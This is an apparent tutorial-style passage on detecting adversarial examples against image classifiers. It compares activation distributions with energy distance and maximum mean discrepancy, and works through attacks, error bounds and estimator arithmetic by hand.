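# Detecting adversarial examples by comparing activation distributions with energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy

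## Adversarial examples, activations and the comparison of two samples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, two photographs look identical to a person, but an image classifier labels only one of them correctly. In one family of statistical detection methods, the defender records the classifier's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for trusted inputs and for suspect ones, then measures how far apart the two collections are. Two measures that recur in the literature are energy distance, which uses average distances between points, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses average similarities.

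Detection is a more modest aim than defence. In their review, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) distinguish a defence, which tries to make the classifier label the altered input correctly, from a detector, which only has to flag the altered input so that the system can reject it.

### From an image to a predicted class

An image enters a classifier as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey-scale picture and three per pixel for a colour one, usually scaled from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. In a simple network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a set of constants and applies a non-linear function. The resulting list of numbers becomes the next layer's input. A layer's activation is the list it produces for a given input. Szegedy, Zaremba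 and colleagues write the activation for an image x as φ(x) in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

The network computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For example, if a classifier with three classes produces logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the softmax output is about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the largest value, here the first. Like most authors, Carlini and Wagner treat the softmax output as a probability distribution over the classes (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2016), but predictions with an output of 0.67 are not necessarily right two times in three.

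Softmax discards some information. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same output as 2, 1 and 0, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Doubling the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 doesn't change the predicted class but raises the top softmax value from 0.67 to 0.87. So a detector that uses softmax output gets somewhat different information from one that uses logits. A third option is to use the penultimate layer, just before the class scores. It may have hundreds of activations, whereas a ten-class problem has only ten logits. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) call these activations semantic features in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reasoning that a well-trained network has by then extracted what it needs to tell the classes apart.

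### Adversarial examples and the limit on the change

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples". They took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make the network assign a class of their choosing, such as "ostrich". The changes were hardly perceptible, yet they reduced accuracy far more than random noise did. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but left about half of them correctly classified. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero on the networks they were made for.

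Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that such small perturbations can be enough because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a unit in the network adds up n pixels, each multiplied by a weight, and the attacker shifts every pixel by a small amount ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. The total then rises by ε × n × m, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. With 784 pixels, a shift of 0.1 and an m of 0.05, the total rises by 3.92. In a linear classifier, a change of that size could easily reorder logits such as 2, 1 and 0. This is one of several explanations, and theorists were still studying the phenomenon when *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) appeared.

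*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples formally. Let x be an image that the classifier labels correctly. Another image z is adversarial for x if the classifier assigns it to a different class, if the distance between x and z is at most the perturbation limit ε (epsilon), and if z is a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. Gao and colleagues define the adversarial version of x slightly differently, as the image within the limit that gives the classifier the largest loss, which is the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. A large loss usually but not always means a wrong label.

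The changes that ε permits depend on how distance is measured. Carlini and Wagner describe three common measures: L∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L0 is the number of pixels that differ. If an attacker shifts all 784 pixels of a small grey-scale image by 0.1, the L∞ distance is 0.1, the L2 distance is 2.8 and the L0 distance is 784. If the attacker turns one black pixel white, all three distances equal 1. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these distances matches human perception exactly.

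Most experiments on statistical detection use L∞. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which allows steps of 1/255, so a limit ε of 8/255 (about 0.03) lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps. Some experiments use much larger limits. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on handwritten digits, arguing that the pixels are essentially "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the altered digits easily. That argument does not apply to colour photographs, and a detection score is hard to interpret unless ε is reported with it.

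### Five attacks and two sets of images

An attack is a procedure for finding adversarial examples. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, works out for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and then moves every pixel by ε in that direction, in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here y is the correct class, L is the loss, and ∇ₓ L is its gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with respect to each pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and moves the image back into the allowed region whenever a step takes it outside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from many random starting points and presented it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. Some later papers call it the "Madry" attack.

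The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that makes a chosen wrong class win, rather than fixing ε in advance. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that remains until the wrong class has the largest logit. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) alters only a few pixels, chosen by their influence on the class scores. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) needed to change about 4% of the input features on average, or some 31 of 784 pixels. AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, runs a fixed set of four attacks without tuning: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, another gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses the classifier's output scores but no gradients.

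All of these except Square Attack are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker knows the classifier's weights. Aldahdooh and colleagues also distinguish attackers by what they know about the detector. A zero-knowledge adversary attacks the classifier without knowing about any detector, while a perfect-knowledge adversary knows the detector's details and uses them to design the attack, which researchers call an adaptive attack. A detector that catches zero-knowledge attacks may still miss adaptive ones.

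The usual test beds are two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles. These images vary much more than the digits and are harder to classify.

### Two sets and one distribution

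The defender compares two sets of activations. The reference set contains the activations of clean examples, which are inputs that nobody has manipulated, and the test set contains the activations under suspicion. Suppose the reference set comes from a distribution P and the test set from a distribution Q. In a two-sample test, the null hypothesis is that P and Q are the same. The defender computes a distance between the two sets and rejects the null hypothesis if the distance is too large.

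The test needs a threshold for "too large", because even two batches of twenty clean sevens will be some distance apart, since handwriting varies. The usual approach is to compute a p-value, the probability of a distance at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds, and to reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a level fixed beforehand, typically 0.05.

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the two distributions differ, but not why. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) state in *USAD* that the test is for equal distributions, so a harmless shift in the data may also trigger it. A new camera or a change in lighting could in principle have this effect.

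The choice of clean examples for the reference set also matters. Activations of clean sevens differ from those of clean threes for reasons unrelated to attacks, so a defender may keep a separate reference set for each class. Because the true class of a suspicious input is unknown, the defender has to use the predicted class. If an attack causes a three to be classified as a seven, the defender compares its activation with those of genuine sevens.

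These tests work on sets of inputs. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, name this as the main limitation of statistical tests, because one example is too little to estimate the distribution it came from. They compare the result to an intrusion detection system that reveals an intrusion without identifying it. If four inputs in a batch of twenty are adversarial and the test flags the batch, the defender still has to separate those four from the sixteen clean ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe the test as a monitor. The system queues recent queries, runs the test whenever enough have accumulated, and passes a flagged batch to other defences or a human inspector.

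A defender can compute the distance between a reference set and a test set of one activation, as Saha, Kumar and colleagues (2019) did in *Attack Agnostic Statistical Method for Adversarial Detection*. This distance measures how unusual that activation is, which is useful for spotting outliers but is not evidence about a whole distribution.

### False-alarm rate, power and AUC

The false-alarm rate, or type I error rate, is the share of clean test sets that the detector wrongly flags. At a rate of 5%, the detector flags an average of one in every twenty clean sets.

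Power is the share of adversarial test sets that the detector flags at a fixed false-alarm rate. Reports of power need to include this rate because, as Gao and colleagues observe, a detector could avoid missing any attack by rejecting all incoming data.

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial test set scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 50% is chance level, and 100% means every adversarial set scores higher than every clean one.

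The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being the ROC curve, which plots power against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) contains a short proof that the area and the probability are the same number. In practice one can count. Suppose a detector has scored three adversarial and four clean test sets by their distance from the reference set:

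| Distance | Test set | Clean sets with a smaller distance |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | adversarial | 4 |
| 7 | adversarial | 4 |
| 6 | clean | |
| 4 | adversarial | 3 |
| 3 | clean | |
| 2 | clean | |
| 1 | clean | |

There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair an adversarial set with a clean one. The adversarial set has the larger distance in 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 of them, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 92%. A tie counts as half a win, the convention in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026). If the clean set with a distance of 6 had a distance of 7 instead, one pair would be tied, the count would be 10.5 and the AUC would be 87.5%. The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, a classical test for a difference between two groups, is based on the same count. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) traces this connection to work by Hanley and McNeil in 1982.

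The counting did not use a threshold. With a threshold of 5, this detector would catch two of the three adversarial sets and raise one false alarm among the four clean ones. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 would catch all three, still with one false alarm.

### From pixels to activations, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, Grosse and colleagues applied the two distances to raw inputs: MNIST pixels and the features of Android applications and medical samples. They used MMD for the formal test. They acknowledge in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks can defeat the method, and Carlini and Wagner found the same year that the MMD test mostly failed to tell adversarial images from clean ones.

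In 2019, Saha and colleagues compared network outputs instead of raw images, arguing that raw images have so many dimensions that comparing them requires large samples. They applied softmax to the logits and compared the resulting vectors class by class, using both energy distance and MMD. They tested FGSM and PGD with ε from 0.01 to 0.3 and reported their results as AUC scores.

Gao and colleagues (preprint 2020, conference paper 2021) re-examined the formal test and the earlier failure. They attributed the failure to how others had used MMD rather than to MMD itself. Their version takes features from the penultimate layer, tunes the similarity function to increase the test's power, and allows for adversarial examples that are not independent of one another, as when an attacker makes several from one image.

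By 2026, Zhou and colleagues had kept the penultimate-layer features but questioned the distance, arguing that MMD mainly detects a shift in the average position of the activations in a mathematical space defined by the similarity function. They added two statistics of their own, one for how widely the activations spread and one for how they respond to small random noise. They tested these with L∞ limits as low as 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

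## Why adversarial activations might follow a different distribution

A two-sample test can catch adversarial examples only if they follow a different distribution from clean ones. Grosse and colleagues argued that they must, whichever attack produced them. This argument holds fairly well for images but largely fails for activations, at least when they are grouped the way a defender has to group them.

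### The argument by contradiction

Grosse and colleagues consider one class at a time, for example handwritten sevens, and distinguish three distributions. The real distribution covers everything that is truly a seven. The learned distribution is the approximation that the classifier picks up from a limited number of training examples. The adversarial distribution covers the altered sevens. The argument then runs as follows:

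1. An altered seven is still a seven, so the adversarial distribution is consistent with the real one.
2. The classifier correctly labels inputs that follow the learned distribution.
3. The classifier mislabels the altered sevens.
4. The altered sevens therefore do not follow the learned distribution, since otherwise the classifier would get them right.

A consistent test, which detects any real difference once the samples are large enough, should then detect this one. Grosse and colleagues used experiments to find how large the samples must be, and 10 to 100 inputs were usually enough when they tested pixels.

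The second step needs some repair. A classifier draws boundaries between classes and need not represent any distribution of images, so in practice the training images have to stand in for the learned distribution. The classifier also mislabels a few clean images, so the argument has to rest on error rates. Two groups of inputs from the same distribution would have the same expected error rate, but altered sevens have a much higher error rate than clean sevens.

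The argument applies to inputs that the model gets wrong, rather than to inputs in general, and adversarial examples are one way of producing such inputs. Steps 2 to 4 would also apply to a set of unmanipulated sevens that the classifier gets wrong.

### A lower bound from two error rates

Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, turn the comparison of error rates into a bound. It involves the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For a classifier with two classes, and on the assumption that the attack leaves every true label unchanged, they prove that

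adversarial error ≤ clean error + d₁

where d₁ is twice the total variation distance between clean and adversarial inputs. If the model is wrong on 95% of adversarial examples and 5% of clean ones, d₁ is at least 0.90 and the total variation distance at least 0.45.

A more direct route gives twice as much. Let B be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. Because true labels do not change, B is the same set for clean and adversarial inputs. The total variation distance is at least as large as the difference on any single set, so

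total variation ≥ P(B | adversarial) − P(B | clean) = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90

The published proof loses the factor of two because it sums the gaps between the two densities everywhere, which counts each displaced portion of probability twice, once where it was removed and once where it was added. The direct version also works for any number of classes.

A distance of 0.90 is very large. A detector that flagged exactly the inputs in B would catch 95% of adversarial examples with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and it could test each input individually instead of in batches. But a defender cannot compute B, because that requires knowing the true label of each image to tell whether the model is wrong. A defender who already knew the true labels would not need the classifier.

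The bound also concerns a distance, d₁, that detectors do not measure. Zhang and colleagues point out that d₁ is hard to estimate from finite samples, and use MMD instead. The two can differ greatly. If every clean input were the number 0 and every adversarial input the number 0.01, the total variation distance would be 1, but a measure based on how far apart the points lie would be close to zero.

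This weakens their further conclusion that an attacker who wants to evade a detector must bring the adversarial distribution closer to the clean one, and that the bound then limits the errors the attack can cause. The conclusion is correct for total variation, but an attacker who faces an MMD test only has to reduce MMD, which may be possible while the total variation distance stays at 0.90.

Zhang and colleagues regard it as close to an inherent truth that valid attacks leave labels unchanged. This is reasonable when the limit ε is small, but some images may really change class when it is large. If 10 of every 100 altered images now showed the class that the model predicts, the model would be right about those ten. Its adversarial error would then be 85%, and the bound would be 0.80.

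### True class and predicted class

B is a set of images. An image of a cat and an image of a dog can produce the same activation, and then no calculation on that activation can determine which image the model got wrong. Whether the bound still holds in activation space therefore depends on which activations the defender compares.

Suppose first that the defender compares only images that truly show cats, with the same error rates of 95% and 5%. The network computes its prediction from the activation, so a fixed set of activations leads to answers other than "cat". Altered cat images land in that set 95% of the time and clean ones 5%, so the two activation distributions are also at least 0.90 apart. The defender could compute this set but doesn't know which suspicious inputs show cats. A defender who did know could count the wrong predictions instead of comparing activations.

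In practice the defender groups inputs by predicted class, so all inputs predicted as "dog", clean or adversarial, have activations on the dog side of the decision boundary. The error rates therefore no longer guarantee that clean and adversarial activations within a group follow different distributions.

The guarantee can disappear completely. In a small example, half the images show cats and half show dogs, and the classifier labels all the clean ones correctly. An attack then makes every prediction wrong by giving each altered cat image the activation of a randomly chosen natural dog image, and each altered dog image the activation of a randomly chosen natural cat image.

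| Images compared | Clean activations | Adversarial activations | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly cats | natural cats | natural dogs | 1 |
| Predicted "dog" | natural dogs | natural dogs | 0 |
| All together | half cats, half dogs | half cats, half dogs | 0 |

No distance between distributions, including energy distance and MMD, could detect this attack from activations, whether the defender compared them within each predicted class or pooled the classes, and however many samples the defender collected. The adversarial and clean images themselves would still be as far apart as two distributions can be, since the classifier's error rate is 100% on the former and 0% on the latter. That difference is guaranteed but hard to detect in pixels. A defender who compares activations instead hopes to find a difference more easily, but there may be none to find.

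The distribution of pooled activations does change if the attack alters the balance of predictions. If the attack made the model classify every cat as a dog and left the dogs alone, all the activations would lie on the dog side of the decision boundary instead of half of them, so the total variation distance between the clean and adversarial distributions would be at least 0.5. But the defender could detect this change by counting predictions, and it would look the same as a day on which users happened to send only photographs of dogs.

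The same structure is known from domain adaptation, where a model is trained on one kind of data so that it also works on another. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) construct a case in which each input is a single number. Inputs of the first kind are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and their label is 1 above −0.5 and 0 otherwise. Inputs of the second kind are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and their label is 1 below 1.5 and 0 otherwise. The model's representation adds 1 to the first kind and subtracts 1 from the second, so both are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

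Every distance between the two sets of representations is now zero. But a representation of 0.8 has label 1 if the input was of the first kind and label 0 if it was of the second. At each point, any rule based on the representation alone labels one kind correctly and the other incorrectly, so its two error rates always add up to 100%. If the first kind stands for clean inputs and the second for adversarial ones, a model that makes no errors on clean inputs gets every adversarial input wrong. A rule that uses the original numbers can label both kinds perfectly, much as a person can by looking at the photographs.

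### How close real attacks come

The attack on cats and dogs is realistic. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) alter a source image so that its activation comes as close as possible to that of a "guide" image from another class, while changing no pixel value by more than 10 steps out of 255. They targeted the penultimate layer, which has 4,096 activations, of Caffenet, a network trained on a large collection of photographs. In 100 random pairs, the network never assigned the altered image to the source's class, and in 95 it assigned the image to the guide's class.

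The altered images were also typical of their new neighbourhood. In 71% of pairs the altered image and its guide had the same three nearest neighbours, and in 95% they shared at least two. The altered images also fell among the natural ones in two further checks, one using a Gaussian model fitted around the guide and one using the directions to nearby points. Sabour and colleagues tested individual points, not whole distributions. Still, an attacker who chose guides at random from the natural images of each class would come close to the swap in the table. The method was less reliable on small images and handwritten characters. It worked for some images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, but for others the limit had to be so loose that traces of the guide became visible.

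Sabour and colleagues got different results when they applied the same checks to attacks that aim only at a wrong label. The Gaussian model around the nearest natural neighbour was a poor fit for adversarial images made with the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues. FGSM images also fitted worse than the images made to match a guide. Whether adversarial activations stand out from those of their predicted class therefore depends on the attack and has to be measured.

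*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures how PGD attacks with ε = 8/255 change activations on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained two networks well past the point of zero training error, when the penultimate-layer activations of each class cluster tightly around the class average. Measured from the overall average, the class averages have equal lengths, and each pair is separated by the same angle of about 96 degrees. After the attack, the researchers grouped the activations by predicted class and computed new averages. These pointed in nearly the same directions as the clean averages of those classes, so the attack had moved activations from one class's cluster toward another's, which the paper calls "cluster leaping". However, the lengths of the new averages varied from class to class, and the individual activations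 were more scattered than the clean ones.

This is an imperfect version of the cat-and-dog swap, and a statistical distance could detect the imperfections. Su and colleagues took these measurements on training images, where clean activations cluster unusually tightly. Clean activations on held-out images do not cluster this way, so the contrast may be weaker there.

The layer also matters. Su and colleagues classified attacked images by the nearest class average in an early layer and got about 40% right, although the full network got none right. Many attacked images therefore still resemble their true class in that layer. A defender who compared early activations within each predicted class might detect cats that the network had labelled as dogs, although early layers usually have far more activations, which can make the comparison harder.

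### Why ordinary attacks may leave a trace

Saha and colleagues hypothesize that the activations of clean examples of a class differ from those of adversarial examples misclassified into it. They illustrate this with a sketch, not a plot of measured activations. In the sketch, the clean activations of each class form a cluster, while the adversarial ones have crossed the boundary into the wrong class but lie far from its cluster.

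Adversarial activations might follow a different distribution because the region a network assigns to a class is much larger than the part natural images occupy, and an ordinary attack only has to get into the region. Suppose that natural dog images have a "dog" logit between 6 and 10 points above the "cat" logit. If an attack on a cat image stops as soon as the "dog" logit leads by 0.5, the altered image is well outside the usual range, but if the attack continues until the lead is 8, the image is within the range on this measure.

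Zhou and colleagues propose two more specific causes, one of which is abnormal spread. Clean activations lie on or near a limited surface within the space of all possible activations, and attacks push inputs off it. As a result, adversarial activations may be either more or less scattered than clean ones, while their average position hardly moves. Zhou and colleagues base this on earlier detectors, including one by Ma and colleagues, who found that the neighbourhoods of adversarial examples extend in more directions than those of clean examples.

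The other cause is instability near decision boundaries. An attack with a small perturbation limit ε moves an input just across a boundary, often by exploiting fragile patterns. Adding a little random noise should therefore shift the adversarial input's activation less stably than a clean input's.

To see how strongly the two causes are present, Zhou and colleagues measured both on a CIFAR-10 network, with batches of 50 and ε at 1/255. They defined spread as one minus the average similarity between two activations in a batch, where identical activations score 1 and distant ones nearly 0. The average difference in spread from clean examples was:

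| Attack | Difference in spread |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.046 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.070 |
| PGD | 0.080 |
| FGSM | 0.140 |

FGSM, the simplest of the four attacks, changed the spread of activations three times as much as AutoAttack did. These are absolute differences, so the adversarial activations could have been either more or less scattered than the clean ones. Two clean batches would also differ somewhat by chance. FGSM examples also lay closest to a decision boundary, but they were compared only with other attacks, so this is not evidence that adversarial activations lie closer to a boundary than clean ones do.

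Of the two causes, only instability could in principle expose even a perfect swap of cats and dogs. Such a swap is undetectable from one activation per input. But an altered cat with exactly the activation of a natural dog might still respond differently to noise, which a detector can measure by adding noise to the input and recording how the activation moves, as one of the two statistics of Zhou and colleagues does.

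## Energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy

The defender needs a number that grows with any trace an attack leaves in the activations. Energy distance and MMD both provide such a number by comparing points in pairs, so neither requires estimating the two distributions. Energy distance, which statisticians developed, is a special case of MMD, which machine-learning researchers developed.

### Energy distance

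Let X and X′ be two independent draws from the reference distribution P, and Y and Y′ two independent draws from the test distribution Q. The squared energy distance is

D²(P, Q) = 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

where E stands for the expected value and ‖·‖ for straight-line length. The first term is twice the average distance between a clean activation and a suspicious one. On its own, that average would be misleading, because clean sevens also lie some distance from one another. The other two terms therefore subtract the average distance between two clean activations and the average distance between two suspicious ones. If P and Q are the same distribution, all three averages have the same value a, and the result is 2a − a − a = 0.

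Gábor Székely introduced energy distance in the 1980s and named it after Newton's potential energy. *Energy statistics* (Székely and Rizzo, 2013) treats it as one of a class of statistics based on distances. Some papers use "energy distance" to mean D², and others use it to mean the square root, D. Saha and colleagues use it for D, whereas *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, 2013) uses it for D². The choice doesn't affect AUC, because taking the square root never changes which of two sets has the larger distance.

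### Three ways to write MMD

MMD starts from functions. Take any function f that assigns a number to each activation, and compare its average over P with its average over Q. If the averages differ, so do the distributions. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define MMD as the largest such difference over a class F of functions:

MMD(P, Q) = max over f in F of [ E f(X) − E f(Y) ]

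(Strictly, this is a supremum, since some classes have no maximum.) The class F must be neither too large nor too small. If F contained every function with values between 0 and 1, one of them would equal 1 at every reference point and 0 at every test point, so even two clean batches would look completely different. If F contained only linear functions, the comparison would miss any difference other than a shift in the mean.

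Gretton and colleagues choose the class by means of a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how alike two points are. The most common is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical points, about 0.61 for points a distance σ apart and about 0.01 at 3σ. The length σ is the bandwidth. (Some papers divide by σ² instead of 2σ², so a bandwidth of 1 in their notation corresponds to about 0.71 here.)

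Now place a bump k(x, ·) on each activation x. Sums and differences of such bumps, together with their limits, form a space of functions known as a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Its inner product is such that two bumps, at x and at y, have the inner product k(x, y). The class F consists of the functions in this space with length at most 1. The average bump, μ_P = E k(X, ·), is the mean embedding of P, and with a Gaussian kernel one can picture it as a smoothed map of where the activations lie. Averaging f over P gives the same number as taking the inner product of f with μ_P. The difference in averages is therefore the inner product of f with μ_P − μ_Q, which is largest when f points in the direction of μ_P − μ_Q. This gives the second form:

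MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖

Squaring this length and multiplying out gives the third form, the one that people compute:

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y)

The signs are the reverse of those in the energy distance because a kernel measures similarity instead of distance.

The best f is called the witness function. It is positive where clean activations are denser and negative where suspicious ones are. The user fixes the kernel beforehand, and the kernel and the data then determine the witness function. Grosse and colleagues and Saha and colleagues both mistakenly call f the kernel, and describe it as chosen to make the difference in means as large as possible.

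### Estimates from two finite sets

Suppose the reference set contains m activations x₁, …, x_m and the test set n activations y₁, …, y_n. The simplest estimator replaces each expected value with an average over all pairs:

D² ≈ (2/mn) Σ ‖x_i − y_j‖ − (1/m²) Σ ‖x_i − x_j‖ − (1/n²) Σ ‖y_i − y_j‖

MMD² ≈ (1/m²) Σ k(x_i, x_j) + (1/n²) Σ k(y_i, y_j) − (2/mn) Σ k(x_i, y_j)

These estimators are biased because the sums within each set pair every point with itself. These pairs have distance 0 and similarity 1, so each set looks more compact than its distribution is. The unbiased estimators leave out these pairs and divide by m(m − 1) and n(n − 1) instead of m² and n². They need at least two points in each set, so only the biased estimators work when the test set has a single point.

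The bias is larger for smaller sets. For two clean sets of sizes m and n, the biased estimate of D² averages a(1/m + 1/n), where a is again the average distance between two clean activations. With 100 reference activations, this average is 0.06a for a test set of 20 and 0.21a for a test set of 5. A defender who uses the biased version should compare a score only with scores from clean sets of the same size. The unbiased version averages zero for clean sets of any size, but it can be negative.

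Both estimators use every pair, so their cost grows with (m + n)². A reference set of 100 and a test set of 20 give 7,140 distinct pairs, which is trivial, but two sets of 1,000 give almost two million. Gretton and colleagues also describe a version with linear cost. It takes two points from each set at a time, computes

k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁)

and averages the results without using any point twice. This average is unbiased and needs hardly any memory, but it varies more from sample to sample. Gretton and colleagues recommend the full version when data are scarce, as they are in a batch of twenty suspicious inputs.

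### An example by hand

Take activations that are single numbers, with the reference set {0, 1} and the test set {3, 4}. The four distances between the sets are 3, 4, 2 and 3, with an average of 3. Within each set, the four ordered pairs have distances 0, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.5. The biased estimate is

D² = 2 × 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 5

For MMD with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the similarity at distances 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 1, 0.6065, 0.1353, 0.0111 and 0.0003. The average within each set is (1 + 0.6065 + 0.6065 + 1)/4 = 0.8033. The average between the sets is (0.0111 + 0.0003 + 0.1353 + 0.0111)/4 = 0.0395. Hence

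MMD² = 0.8033 + 0.8033 − 2 × 0.0395 ≈ 1.53

The witness function gives the same answer. Before scaling, its value at each point is the average similarity to the reference set minus the average similarity to the test set. These values are 0.798 at 0, 0.730 at 1, −0.730 at 3 and −0.798 at 4, so the function's average over the reference set exceeds its average over the test set by 1.53. The function's length is √1.53 ≈ 1.24. Dividing by that length, as the definition requires, leaves a difference of 1.24, which is the unsquared MMD.

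The unbiased estimates are 4 for the squared energy distance D² and 1.13 for squared MMD. If the test set were also {0, 1}, the biased estimate of D² would be 0 and the unbiased estimate would be −1.

If the test set moves to {30, 31}, the average distance between the sets rises to 30, and D² rises to 60 − 1 = 59. Squared MMD rises only to 1.61, because the similarity between the sets was already close to zero, leaving only the similarity within the sets, 2 × 0.8033. The Gaussian kernel saturates, giving nearly the same value for all distances beyond a few bandwidths. This does little harm if the defender only wants to flag the test set, since both positions are far from the reference set. But MMD with a small bandwidth barely distinguishes which of two distant sets is farther away. Energy distance keeps growing as the sets move apart, but this also allows a few very remote activations to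 dominate it.

Limits of this kind help in checking published figures. A Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1, so squared MMD cannot exceed 2, and MMD cannot exceed 1.41. Two images of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1 are at most 28 apart, so D² cannot exceed 56. Grosse and colleagues report averages over sets of 1,000 digit images that exceed these limits, with an MMD of 2.16 for one altered set and an energy distance of 131 even between unmodified training and test images. Their figures must include extra scaling, so only comparisons within the same column of their table are safe.

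### Energy distance is an MMD

Sejdinovic and colleagues proved that the two distances belong to the same family. Choose any fixed point z₀ and define a kernel from distances:

k(x, y) = ½ ( ‖x − z₀‖ + ‖y − z₀‖ − ‖x − y‖ )

This is a valid kernel because straight-line distance has a property known as negative type. Write p for E‖X − z₀‖ and q for E‖Y − z₀‖. The three terms of MMD² are then

- E k(X, X′) = p − ½ E‖X − X′‖
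- E k(Y, Y′) = q − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖
- 2E k(X, Y) = p + q − E‖X − Y‖

Adding the first two and subtracting the third cancels p and q, and with them the arbitrary point z₀:

MMD² = E‖X − Y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖ − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖ = ½ D²

The same algebra works for sample averages. In the example, with z₀ = 0, the kernel of two non-negative numbers is the smaller of the two. Its average is 0.25 within {0, 1}, 3.25 within {3, 4} and 0.5 between them, so MMD² = 0.25 + 3.25 − 2 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is half the energy distance of 5.

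Grosse and colleagues correctly describe energy distance as a special case of MMD, but they are wrong that it is the case "where one does not apply any kernel". The closest thing to using no kernel is using the plain inner product of two activation vectors, which reduces MMD to the distance between the two means. That distance is 0 for the sets {−1, 1} and {−3, 3}, which have the same mean, but their squared energy distance is 2 × 3 − 1 − 3 = 2.

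Using energy distance therefore also means choosing a kernel, and different kernels can rank the same changes differently. Grosse and colleagues found that blurring the digits raised MMD from 0.105 to 1.021, while an FGSM attack with ε = 0.275 raised it to 0.603. The ranking was reversed for energy distance, which rose from 131 to 214 under the attack but fell slightly, to 129, under blurring.

### What a distance of zero guarantees

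A kernel is characteristic if the MMD it defines is zero only when P and Q are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but a polynomial kernel of degree two is not, because it compares only means, variances and correlations. Gretton and colleagues point out that the polynomial kernel cannot separate two distributions that agree in mean and variance but differ in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. The distance kernel is characteristic for distributions with a finite average distance, so energy distance "characterizes equality of distributions" (Rizzo and Székely, 2016, *Energy distance*).

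This guarantee applies to the distributions, not to finite samples from them. A test can miss a real difference that is smaller than the usual variation between clean batches. The estimation error of MMD shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size, so a test with a characteristic kernel will detect any fixed difference given enough samples, but twenty activations may not be enough.

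Gretton and colleagues show that no two-sample test can give such a guarantee. To adapt their argument to this setting, suppose someone stores 400 clean images and then sends batches of 20, drawing each image at random from the store, with replacement. The distribution behind these batches has only 400 possible values, so it differs from the distribution of clean images in general. But about 62% of the batches contain no repeats, and no test could distinguish such a batch from any other sample of 20 clean images. (Gretton and colleagues give 63% as a lower bound for every batch size m with a store of m² items, but the probability falls towards 61% as m grows.) A larger store would make detection harder.

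### Choosing the bandwidth

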